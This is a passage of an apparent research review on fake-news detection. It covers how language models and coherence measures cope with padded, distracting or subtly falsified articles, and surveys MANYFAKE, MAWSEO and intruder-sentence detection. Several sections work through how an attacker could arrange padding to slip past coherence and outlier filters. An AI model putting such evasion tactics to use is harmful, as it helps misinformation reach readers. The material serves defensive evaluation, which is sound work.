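Stronger models seem to cope better with unrelated text than with text that resembles what they are looking for. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven benchmarks of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document, but by 38.3% with a distractor written to resemble the question. Accuracy fell as the models used more reasoning tokens, perhaps partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

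More recent models did well on a narrower test, in which *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy dropped only from 99.7% to 98.8% and GPT-5.4's from 98.1% to 96.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's dropped from 85.9% to 76.6%. Adding 600 tokens of unimportant text had little effect even on Qwen3 32B, the least robust model in the study.

Khan and T found the same pattern in their small encoder. None of these tests used news articles. If the pattern holds for news, a filter for off-topic text would mostly remove what strong models already handle well.

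### How MANYFAKE mixes truth and falsehood

*Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on false stories that contain varying amounts of truth. Its benchmark, MANYFAKE, has 6,798 synthetic fake news articles. The researchers started from 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged, half of them true and half false. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the articles using six strategies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the ones that imitate an existing article.

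A smaller model, Qwen3 4B, then revised each article in one of four ways, chosen at random:

- adding invented experts, organisations or other sources
- adding invented background and examples
- making the style more like ordinary journalism
- adding general true statements, which the researchers call fact injection

For about half of the articles, Qwen applied the revision one to three times in a row (iterative refinement). For the rest, it produced three versions and picked the one it rated most convincing.

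The researchers gave each model an article's title and text and asked it to answer 1 if the article was more likely fake and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of fake articles each model caught in the iterative-refinement set, which has 565 articles per strategy. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 used medium reasoning.

| Strategy | What the writing model did | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
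| Direct prompting | Invented an event on a given topic | 91.5% | 67.4% | 10.4% |
| False statement expansion | Wrote a story that treats a claim as true | 94.7% | 87.6% | 29.2% |
| Style imitation | Wrote a false story in the style of a real article | 74.9% | 63.7% | 12.4% |
| Contextual fabrication | Invented a background for a claim | 78.1% | 56.5% | 1.6% |
| Minor misrepresentation | Changed small details of a claim | 66.0% | 51.7% | 1.6% |
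| Fact mismatch | Joined a true claim to the context of another story | 65.8% | 47.3% | 1.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash missed 48 of the 565 directly prompted stories but 192 of those with minor misrepresentations. In the other half of the benchmark, it did slightly worse on stories with minor misrepresentations, catching 60.7%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled nearly everything real, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

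Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves detection, mainly for obvious fabrications, but their figures only partly support this. With medium instead of minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's average over the six strategies rose from 70% to 78%, though it gained more on minor misrepresentation (11 points) than on direct prompting (10 points) or false statement expansion (3 points). GPT-5.1's average fell slightly, from 63% without reasoning to 62% with it.

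Reasoning helped more in a simpler test with older models. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) asked models whether single sentences contained misinformation. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's recall from 23% to 58% and barely changed its precision. Because the model checked one sentence at a time, it did not have to find a false detail among dozens of true ones or decide how much that detail should count.

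Reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as what last week's water tests in Brackwater found. GPT-5.1 did comparatively poorly on local and community news, which the researchers suggest is less common in training data.

### What the added facts did

Fact injection is the part of MANYFAKE closest to padding. In the Brackwater story, it might add that lead is toxic and that many towns get their water from reservoirs. Both statements are true and on topic, so they should pass a coherence check, but neither makes it more likely that this reservoir is poisoned.

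Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash caught fewer articles after fact injection or a change of style than after the addition of invented sources or background, with a similar pattern for GPT-5.1 and for both halves of the benchmark. They show these results only in charts. Each strategy's 565 articles are split among four revisions, so each bar in the main chart represents about 140 articles, and a gap of less than about ten points between two bars could easily be due to chance. The repetition of the pattern across strategies and models is better evidence than any one bar.

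Even so, the charts don't show how much true facts helped fake articles evade detection, because Wang and colleagues do not compare the revised articles with unrevised ones. Invented sources may have made articles easier to catch, since a model can recognise that an organisation does not exist. That alone could produce the gap, even if the true facts had no effect. Qwen also revised the article while adding the facts, so fact injection does more than insert text. A better test would add true sentences to an otherwise unchanged article, then compare the result with the original and with a version that has the same amount of neutral text added.

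Every article in the benchmark is fake, so the percentages measure recall, not false positives. A program that labelled everything fake would score 100%. Some of the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o may come from one model being readier to answer "fake".

The comparison between strategies is more reliable, because each model used the same instructions for all six. But those instructions didn't specify how much falsehood makes an article fake. A model that classified a mostly accurate story with one wrong detail as real may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error but classified the article as a whole.

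The correct label is also uncertain for some articles. Two researchers checked a sample of 480 before the revisions. After they removed refusals and other failures, about 4% of the sample still contained news they could not confirm as true or false. The reported checks on the final versions measured only properties such as length, readability and repetition, so we don't know how many of the "true" statements Qwen added were actually true.

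### Small errors and invented evidence

Two smaller studies also suggest that models have trouble with falsehoods that fit the surrounding text. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in documents. In the runs that the models completed properly, they found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements with reversed meanings. With large batches of documents included, the rates fell to 18% and 13%. These samples are small, and most of the absurd insertions used the same phrase.

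*Battling Misinformation* (2025) examined five prompts that were especially effective at misleading open models, and found that they contained subtle distortions instead of plain falsehoods. One placed the Sistine Chapel in Rome, when it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. Because the five prompts were picked for their success, they can't show how often subtle distortions mislead these models.

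If models tend to accept claims, adding true facts could reinforce that tendency. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. Bernardelle and colleagues found the opposite when models received only the claim. Llama 3.1 70B rejected 91% of the false claims in FEVEROUS but accepted only 34% of the true ones. True facts might not make a model like that more likely to accept a claim, so the effect of fact injection probably varies from model to model.

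Invented evidence for the claim itself can greatly change how a model rates it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated evidence. A single model, in different roles, wrote the evidence, criticised it and rewrote it until it contained no obvious errors. This evidence raised GPT-5's average rating of the most subtle false claims from 1.94 to 3.91. Evidence from an earlier, simpler method lowered the rating to 1.72, so adding supporting text does not always make a claim more convincing.

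The added text is false and directly supports the claim, so it isn't padding. Wan and colleagues didn't test neutral text of the same length. Their result still matters for defences based on coherence, because text written to support a claim is on topic almost by definition.

### False alarms on real news

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) provides some of the evidence on false positives that MANYFAKE lacks. Four models without access to outside sources classified real articles from GossipCop, and Lai compared their false-positive rates on celebrity stories and on hard news such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for celebrity stories, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap, though they may still have wrongly flagged many articles of both kinds.

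Rewriting the celebrity stories in a hard-news style changed the results only slightly and inconsistently. In some of their explanations, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker roughly halved its false alarms without a detectable loss of recall, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

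There is evidence that language models still rely on style, although Lai's rewriting result might suggest otherwise. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) changed the emotional tone of articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop. The detectors, which included language models without special training for the task, were more likely to label neutral articles real, and more fake articles passed as real after a neutral rewrite. Both results can be right, because Lai rewrote true stories and this study also rewrote false ones. A flat tone may help a false story pass even if it does little for a true story on a subject that the model tends to label fake.

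### Claims expanded into long articles

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, tested a system of several cooperating programs, or agents, on 500-word articles. GPT-4o mini wrote the articles from 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact. One agent collects text from web pages, others route it and check that nothing has been skipped, and one decides whether it is false.

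That last agent searches a database of false headlines for the one most similar to the article. Llama 3.1 8B then decides whether the article and the headline make the same claim. With the best of three search models, the system caught 99.3% of the false articles and passed 95.2% of the true ones. With the other two, it still caught over 99% of the false articles but passed only about 79% of the true ones.

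Aldahoul and Zaki report that Llama without the database caught 0% of the false articles, but they had asked it to summarise each article and counted an article as caught only if Llama refused. When they asked directly whether the short headlines contained misinformation, Llama caught 53% of the false ones and passed 69% of the true ones. They did not ask this about the long articles, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the extra text affected Llama's judgement.

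The 99.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because the database contained the same false headlines that GPT-4o mini had expanded. The system only had to recognise a known claim in a longer text, not work out whether a new claim was true. The 500 words were all about the headline, which probably made the match easier.

Unrelated padding could make it harder to match an article to the false headline it repeats. The search model turns each text into a vector and compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose, as a simplification, that an article's vector is one part claim and three parts padding, with the two at right angles. Its similarity to the false headline is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32, while its similarity to a headline about the padding's subject could be as high as 0.95. The system retrieves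 only the closest headline, so the one that matches the claim might not be passed to Llama.

Splitting the article into short pieces and searching for each separately would reduce this risk. The collecting agent does split web pages, but Aldahoul and Zaki did not test the system on articles with unrelated padding. Splitting wouldn't help with a new falsehood. If no fact-checker had yet written about Brackwater's reservoir, the database would contain nothing matching the story, and the system would pass it as factual with or without the library paragraph.

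## Semantic coherence and how it is measured

A platform with no evidence about Brackwater's water can still check whether the article is coherent. Local coherence is how well each sentence follows from the one before it, and thematic coherence is how much the parts of a text share the same topics.

People easily confuse coherence with several other properties. A text is fluent if its sentences are well formed, and it has low perplexity if a language model finds its words easy to predict. It is factually consistent if its statements do not contradict each other, and true if they match the world. A text can have any of these properties and lack another:

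| Text | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor drove to the reservoir in an old van. Old vans are popular with surfers. Surfers like cold water." | Local coherence | Thematic coherence |
| "They found none. The reservoir is long and narrow. Engineers tested it for lead." | Thematic coherence | Local coherence |
| "Engineers tested the reservoir. Peel the potatoes, then boil them until soft." | Fluency | Both kinds of coherence |
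| "Terms and conditions apply. Once upon a time there was a king. All rights reserved." | Low perplexity, since each is a stock phrase | Both kinds of coherence |
| "The test found no lead. The lead it found came from old pipes." | Both kinds of coherence | Factual consistency |
| "The reservoir is poisoned. Its lead level has been illegal since March." | Factual consistency | Truth |
| "Paris is the capital of France. Lead is a metal." | Truth | Both kinds of coherence |

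The false story about the reservoir is also fluent and coherent, so measuring coherence cannot show that it is false. At most, it can show that someone has added something to the story.

Perplexity is a tempting substitute for coherence because any language model can compute it. The surprisal of a word w is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

and the perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the average surprisal. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/8, each surprisal is 3 and the perplexity is 8.

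However, a word can be easier to predict because it appeared earlier, even when it makes the text incoherent. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The models gave "apple" a higher surprisal here than in a coherent version where she had eaten an apple before, but a lower surprisal than in a version that was also incoherent but had not mentioned apples earlier. Padding an article with its own keywords might lower its perplexity in the same way. Conversely, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that stories written by people were less predictable than stories by language models, yet scored higher on coherence.

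### Measuring the links between sentences

The most common measure of local coherence starts with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each sentence. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For a text with n sentences and embeddings v₁, …, vₙ, local coherence is the average over neighbours:

[cos(v₁, v₂) + cos(v₂, v₃) + … + cos(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)] / (n − 1)

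Embedding similarity only approximates coherence, because similar sentences need not follow from each other. For example, "The test found lead" and "The test found no lead" have similar embeddings in many systems. "The dam cracked" and "Families fled the valley" make sense together but may have fairly low similarity.

An entity grid instead tracks the people and things that a text mentions. Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced it in 2005. Each row is a sentence and each column an entity. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has another role and a dash if it is absent. Here is the grid for four short sentences, the third of which is an intruder:

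| Sentence | mayor | reservoir | lead | cook | potatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor inspected the reservoir. | S | O | – | – | – |
| The reservoir contained lead. | – | S | O | – | – |
| The cook peeled the potatoes. | – | – | – | S | O |
| The mayor closed the reservoir. | S | O | – | – | – |

Reading down a column gives transitions such as O→S. The share of each type of transition is

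share(a → b) = number of a → b transitions / [entities × (sentences − 1)]

This grid has 5 × 3 = 15 transitions, and only one of them shows an entity appearing in two consecutive sentences (the reservoir, in the first two). Without the inserted sentence about the cook, there are six transitions, and two of them show the reservoir appearing in consecutive sentences. Adding that sentence therefore lowers the share of such transitions from 33% to 7%. A program learns from examples which shares are typical of coherent text. The method could miss an inserted sentence about the mayor's holiday, which would repeat an entity while changing the subject.

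Some newer methods also use the relations between sentences, such as cause and contrast. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) combines these relations with the entities in a text and tests the combined approach on emails, reviews and other texts that people had rated for coherence.

### Measuring topics

To measure thematic coherence, a program can use a topic model to compare the mixture of topics p in one part of a text with the mixture q in another. Two common distances are

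Chebyshev distance = the largest |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all topics i

Euclidean distance = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

Suppose the opening of an article is 70% about water, 20% about local politics and 10% about health, and the rest of the article is 30%, 30% and 40% about the same topics. The largest difference is 40 percentage points, for water, so the Chebyshev distance is 0.4. The Euclidean distance is √(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.51. A larger distance means less thematic coherence.

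Another option is to compare every sentence with every other sentence, instead of only with its neighbours, and average the cosine similarities. The result doesn't depend on the order of the sentences, so it measures how closely the whole text keeps to one subject.

### One intruder and ten added sentences

For example, a text might have five sentences about the reservoir, any two of which have a similarity of 0.6. An attacker inserts a sentence about the library after the third, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.2. The five neighbouring pairs now have similarities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the average similarity between neighbours falls from 0.60 to 0.44.

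Suppose the attacker instead appends ten sentences about the library to the original five. These also have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.2 to the sentences about the reservoir. Of the fourteen joins, only the one where the subject changes is weak. The average is (13 × 0.6 + 0.2)/14 = 0.57, almost as high as before the attack, although two thirds of the text is now padding.

The table compares this average with three other measures. To calculate the topic distance, the program compares the first three sentences with the rest. Each reservoir sentence is 90% about water and 10% about town services, and each library sentence is the reverse.

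| Version | Average of neighbours | Lowest neighbour | Average of all pairs | Topic distance, opening to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five sentences | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| One library sentence inserted | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Ten library sentences appended | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Ten library sentences, two after each original one | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The average similarity between neighbouring sentences barely reveals the appended block, while the topic distance shows it clearly. If the attacker spreads the same ten sentences evenly through the article, the topic distance is zero because the opening and the rest contain the same mixture of topics, but the average reveals the change because most neighbouring sentences are now only weakly related. Comparing all pairs of sentences detects both versions.

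An attacker can even raise the average similarity between neighbouring sentences. If the ten appended sentences had a similarity of 0.8 to each other, this average would be 0.70, higher than for the original article.

The lowest similarity drops to 0.2 in every altered version and shows where the text changes subject. But honest articles change subject too, and longer ones have more chances to do so. If each join in an honest article independently has a 2% chance of falling below the alarm threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 18% for an article with ten joins and 55% for one with forty. An attacker can also add a sentence that links the reservoir to the library, which replaces one very weak join with two moderate ones.

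*Text Coherence Analysis Based on Deep Neural Network* (2017) multiplies local scores together so that a single incoherent passage lowers the whole document's score. Multiplying has the same problem with length. If a model gives each good join a 95% probability of being coherent and the weak one 20%, the article with ten appended sentences scores 0.95¹³ × 0.2, or about 0.10. An untouched article of 46 sentences scores 0.95⁴⁵, which is also about 0.10.

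### Fake text and tampered text

Fake news could be less coherent than real news even if tampering did not make text less coherent, and vice versa. The first claim is about different articles by different writers, while the second is about the same article before and after someone adds to it. A careful writer's false story can be coherent until someone pads it, and an accurate article can be rambling and incoherent without any tampering.

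A coherence-based defence against padding relies on the claim that tampering makes an article less coherent. However, a platform usually sees only the altered version, so it has to judge whether the article is unusually incoherent compared with others. Natural differences in coherence between honest articles therefore matter as much as the effect of the padding. If fake articles are less coherent than honest ones even before tampering, a coherence filter might catch some of them for reasons unrelated to tampering.

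### Are fake articles less coherent?

In *On the Coherence of Fake News Articles*, Singh, Deepak P and Anoop K (2019) measured the coherence of about 17,000 political articles from ISOT and 1,000 articles on health. Two of their measures averaged the similarity of all pairs of sentences in an article, each using a different kind of sentence embedding, and the third compared the entities in the article. Fake articles consistently scored lower.

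Singh and colleagues argue that length does not explain why the real articles were more coherent, because the real articles were longer and longer articles should be less coherent. In ISOT, for example, real articles averaged 14.7 sentences and fake ones 11.6. But the difference in coherence might come from the publishers. The real articles in ISOT all come from Reuters, and those in the health collection come from outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*, while the fake health articles come from known misinformation sites. Professional editing could make the real articles more coherent whether or not they were accurate.

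Dogo, Deepak P and Jurek-Loughrey (2020), in *Exploring Thematic Coherence in Fake News*, tested the idea that the opening of a fake article fits poorly with what follows. They split each article into its first few sentences and the remainder, and trained a topic model on each of seven datasets. They measured the distance between the two parts using 10 to 200 topics. Five-sentence openings gave the clearest difference for most datasets, so they reported those results.

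The table gives average Chebyshev distances. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Dogo and colleagues treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Dataset | Articles (fake / real) | Distance, fake | Distance, real | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLIT (politics) | 122 / 134 | 0.244 | 0.194 | 0.050 | 0.0007 |
| SVDC (war in Syria) | 312 / 352 | 0.298 | 0.252 | 0.046 | 0.0007 |
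| ISOT (politics) | 19,324 / 16,823 | 0.337 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| GMI (politics) | 2,695 / 2,852 | 0.458 | 0.424 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| BuzzFeed-Political | 116 / 127 | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| AMT+C (mixed subjects) | 324 / 317 | 0.257 | 0.238 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| BuzzFeed-Web (politics) | 331 / 1,214 | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.015 | 0.209 |

The average distance was larger for fake articles in all seven datasets, and the gap was significant in five. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's table contradicts it.) The same two datasets lacked a significant gap under both the Euclidean distance and its square.

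These gaps are small compared with the differences between datasets. Real articles from GMI have a much larger average distance than fake ones from POLIT, so a threshold chosen on one collection could fail badly on another. The study also doesn't report the spread among individual articles, which is needed to judge how well the distance separates fake articles from real ones.

The p-values don't fill this gap. Dogo (2023) explains in *Exploring text representations for online misinformation* that the distances were averaged for each number of topics before the test, so the test seems to have compared a handful of averages per class instead of individual articles. This would explain why ISOT has a larger p-value than POLIT, even though it has over 36,000 articles to POLIT's 256 and the difference between its classes is only slightly smaller.

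Length could also explain part of the result. After common words were removed, fake articles had shorter sentences than real ones in every dataset. In BuzzFeed-Political, the averages were 19 words for fake articles and 44 for real ones. A topic model's estimates vary more on short passages because they contain fewer words, so the two parts of an article can look different by chance. The best evidence against this explanation comes from SVDC, which had one of the largest gaps in coherence between fake and real articles, even though their sentences averaged 14.0 and 14.6 words respectively. Both kinds of article in SVDC also reported on the war in a similar format, and the fake ones mostly got details such as locations or casualty numbers wrong.

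The obvious cues in ISOT are not responsible either. Dogo removed "Reuters", "said" and the names of weekdays before building the topic model.

Other measures in the thesis worked less well. Comparing BERT embeddings of an article's opening with those of its summary did not reliably separate fake articles from real ones. Similarity among Twitter comments on the same news event differed significantly between rumours and other posts in only one of five events.

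A classifier trained on the topic mixtures did much better, with 84% accuracy on both AMT+C and BuzzFeed-Web. Those are the two datasets where the coherence gap was not significant, so the classifier was probably using the articles' subjects rather than how well their parts fitted together.

### Fakes written by language models

Dogo and colleagues suggest that fake articles drift off topic because their openings are written to attract attention, several people may contribute to them, and nobody edits them properly. These explanations apply less well to an article that a language model writes in one go.

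Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, had Llama 3.1 8B list the facts in real articles about vaccination, change some of them and rewrite the articles to match. One original directed readers to a map of coronavirus cases in Illinois. The rewritten version said the disease had stopped spreading and offered a map of "confirmed non-cases", which is absurd, but every sentence is about the same subject. With long articles, the model sometimes kept to the list of facts and left out other details. The resulting article was more focused than the original and could well score higher on thematic coherence.

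*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) provides indirect evidence that machine-written fakes look more like real news than human-written fakes do. Its detectors improved when the researchers removed human-written fakes from the data, leaving only machine-written fakes and real news. They infer that a detector trained on all three places machine-written fakes closer than human-written ones to real news in its internal representations. Those representations reflect much more than coherence.

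Language models have been found to write less coherent stories than people, which suggests that some gap in coherence might remain between real articles and machine-written fakes. But those stories described sequences of film images, which is harder than expanding one false claim into a news report. The gap that Dogo and colleagues found is probably smaller for machine-written fakes, and it may reverse when the real article covers several subjects. Running their measure on true and false articles written by the same language model would show whether this is so.

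### Finding an intruder sentence

A coherence defence also needs a model that can recognise incoherent text. Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, tested this with INSteD, a collection of about 179,000 texts from Wikipedia and CNN. In roughly half of them, they replaced one sentence, never the first, with a sentence from another text on a similar subject. They used a program to favour replacements that an existing model had trouble detecting. The replacements are therefore harder to spot than sentences on an unrelated subject would be, though the texts have only three to eight sentences.

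Their best model was ALBERT, a BERT-type encoder whose original training included judging whether two passages were in the right order. The table shows how often it correctly decided whether a text contained an intruder sentence, and its F1 for identifying that sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on whole texts | F1 for the intruder | People: accuracy | People: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
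| CNN | CNN | 97% | 0.96 | 74% | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | CNN | 89% | 0.87 | 74% | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 82% | 0.72 | 67% | 0.36 |
| CNN | Wikipedia | 67% | 0.33 | 67% | 0.36 |

Always answering "no intruder" would be right 51% of the time on CNN and 57% on Wikipedia. Simpler classifiers that used averaged word vectors or ready-made sentence embeddings did no better.

ALBERT's advantage over people is partly misleading. When Shen and colleagues examined 100 altered Wikipedia texts, 27 were wrong only as a matter of fact, such as a building with the wrong address. People had instructions not to check facts, so they had no reason to mark these. ALBERT detected many of them, perhaps because it had seen the original Wikipedia articles in training. That would not help with a new story about Brackwater. (The human figures for CNN come from one of the researchers, who labelled 100 texts.)

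The drop from 82% to 67% on Wikipedia after training on CNN is more worrying for a platform, which receives everything from newswire copy to personal blogs. False alarms are another problem. About 12% of the Wikipedia sentences that ALBERT judged were intruders. It found 65% of them, and 80% of the sentences it flagged were intruders. If intruders were ten times rarer and ALBERT's error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the sentences it flagged would be intruders.

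*Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021) pairs the original and altered versions of the same texts and tests whether a model can identify the more coherent one. Scores on this task are weak evidence of how well a model would filter texts, because a platform rarely has the original for comparison.

More recent tests suggest that a language model's internal activations can reflect incoherence that its output doesn't report. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 pairs of stories that were identical except for one detail, which made a later sentence either fit or clash. In one incoherent story, a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. All the models assigned a lower probability to the sentence when it clashed, and a simple classifier trained on their activations at that point identified the incoherent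 stories about 80% of the time.

When de Langis and colleagues asked the models to rate the stories' coherence from 1 to 7, most barely distinguished the coherent versions from the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave them average ratings of 6.63 and 6.61, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a difference of 1.66 points. Two small reasoning models also struggled to distinguish the versions, and sometimes described harmless details as incoherent.

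The models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist. The stories also contained contradictions, while padding usually just changes the subject, so a model that misses a contradiction might still notice an unrelated paragraph about library hours. Even so, the result gives platforms a reason to test a model's internal signals as well as its answers, especially close to the suspicious sentence. By the end of the story, the classifier's accuracy on the smaller models had fallen to between 50% and 60%, where 50% is chance.

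## Detecting and removing off-topic text

If someone pads the Brackwater story with a paragraph about the library, the obvious remedy is to find that paragraph and take it out before the classifier scores the article. The case for this defence depends on four claims:

1. Padding is off-topic.
2. A program can find off-topic text.
3. Honest articles contain little of it.
4. Removing it restores the right label.

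Each claim is plausible when an attacker inserts a paragraph about library hours into a story about poisoned water. The claims are harder to defend when the attacker chooses the inserted text more carefully or when the filter has to process ordinary news.

### Is padding off-topic?

Padding can share the article's subject, like the earlier sentence about the pine trees beside the reservoir. Attackers can also use text other than padding, such as MALCOM's comments and the true facts in MANYFAKE, which were mostly on topic.

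In *MAWSEO*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) built a program that inserts advertising for illegal online pharmacies into wiki articles. It chooses a paragraph that raises the article in search results, evades the wiki's vandalism detector and suits the article. In one example, the inserted paragraph had a similarity of 0.62 to the article's topic, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary wiki articles. A filter that removed the least typical paragraphs would probably have removed genuine ones first.

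A filter that doesn't stop every attack can still be useful if it makes attacks harder, and there is some evidence that it does. MAWSEO met all of its aims on only about 30% of the articles tried, though one aim was to improve the article's search ranking, which someone padding a false story may not care about. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the paragraphs instead, 75% to 79% passed their test for topic, but only 53% to 59% passed their test for fitting the surrounding text. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably do much better.

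### Comparing each paragraph with the headline

A headline gives a program a fixed subject to compare the rest of the article with. In *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise articles whose body strays from the headline. They had over four million South Korean news articles, far too many to label by hand, so they created mismatched examples by inserting paragraphs from one article into another. They kept the inserted text to less than half of the result and used unaltered articles as examples of a good match.

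This closely resembles how an attacker pads an article. The best network first processes the words in each paragraph, then the sequence of paragraphs, and compares the result with the headline. It classified 90% of the test articles correctly.

Yoon and colleagues also tried scoring each paragraph's mismatch with the headline and using the highest score for the article. If four paragraphs have mismatch scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the article's score is 0.9. Well-matched paragraphs can't dilute this score, but long honest articles are more likely to cause false alarms.

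The researchers ran this version on 232,261 newer articles. All of the 25 highest-scoring articles had mismatched headlines, as did 82% of the top 250. But 250 articles are only about one in a thousand of the total, and the researchers don't know how many mismatched articles scored lower. They had first checked random samples by hand, but found too few mismatches for an evaluation. The real mismatches may also differ from padding. In one example, the headline promised to explain the benefits of yoga, but the article was mainly an advertisement for a yoga programme.

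Lee, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* that implanting paragraphs to create training examples makes articles longer, so a network can partly succeed by learning that long articles are mismatched. To avoid this, they took pairs of articles of similar length from the same news category and swapped half of their sentences. Yoon's network scored 78% on this collection.

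Lee and colleagues designed a network that represents the title, subheading, body and image captions separately and passes information between them. Its accuracy was 91%, but fell to 81% without the subheading and captions. This is a problem for social media posts, many of which have neither. The network also had trouble when the swapped sentences were about the same issue as the title, and with specialised subjects such as medicine and law.

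Swapping removes the length cue, but unlike padding, it also removes half of the original article. A better test would compare padded articles with unaltered articles of the same final length.

### Outliers and improbable text

A program can also look for the odd sentence out without using the headline. One simple outlier score is

outlier score of a sentence = 1 − its average similarity to all the other sentences

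This works well on a single off-topic sentence but can fail badly when the text is heavily padded. In the earlier example, sentences on the same subject have a similarity of 0.6, while a reservoir sentence and a library sentence have a similarity of 0.2.

| Article | Outlier score, reservoir sentences | Outlier score, library sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Five reservoir sentences, one library sentence | 0.48 | 0.80 |
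| Five reservoir sentences, ten library sentences | 0.69 | 0.54 |

In the second article, the sentences about poisoned water are the outliers. A filter that deletes them leaves a harmless article about the library, which the classifier correctly labels "credible", and this is the label the attacker wanted.

Comparing each sentence with the headline avoids this if the headline is about the reservoir, which it usually will be because the attacker wants people to notice the claim. But a post may have no headline, and an attacker can write a vague one.

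Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) reviews their use in search engines. The filters have had some success against passages that an attacking program builds token by token, because these passages often look like gibberish. Programs that select tokens more carefully evade the filters easily.

A perplexity filter might therefore catch a trigger phrase made of unconnected words, but it is unlikely to catch the library paragraph, which is ordinary English. It could even be more likely to flag the genuine story if that contained unusual names, dialect or technical terms.

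### The joins around an inserted paragraph

MAWSEO's paragraphs fitted the topic of the articles well, but they often failed to follow on from the sentence before. Lin and colleagues found that in the original articles, the sentences on either side of the insertion point had an average similarity of 0.60. The average similarity between the sentence before that point and the first sentence of the inserted paragraph was only 0.37.

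In one case, the article had just discussed using a drug to relieve hives. The inserted paragraph began by introducing the same drug as if for the first time and didn't mention hives. A topic check would not flag the insertion, because both passages are about the same drug.

To detect such breaks, Lin and colleagues trained a network to give each pair of passages a coherence score f, based on the entities in them and their meaning. Each training example consisted of the end of one paragraph (a), the start of the paragraph that really followed it (b), and the start of a paragraph from another article (c). The training loss was

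max(0, 1 − f(a, b) + f(a, c))

If the real continuation scores 2.3 and an unrelated one scores 1.8, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores further apart. The loss reaches zero once the real continuation scores at least 1 higher.

An inserted paragraph separates two paragraphs that used to be adjacent. The test in effect compares how well a paragraph follows the one before it with how well the text after it would. If the later text fits better, the paragraph may have been inserted.

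| Articles MAWSEO altered | Insertions detected | Legitimate text passed |
|---|---|---|
| All search results | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| Top 20 search results | 87.5% | 82.4% |

The coherence detector's detection rates are high, considering that the text was chosen to fit the article. After retraining on MAWSEO's insertions, the vandalism detector caught only 50.5% and 81.7% respectively. But the coherence detector also wrongly flagged about 18% of legitimate samples.

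That 18% applies to one sequence of three paragraphs. An article with ten paragraphs contains eight such sequences, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 80% if errors were independent. A wiki can avoid most of this because its stored earlier versions show which paragraph is new, whereas a platform that receives a finished news article has to check every join.

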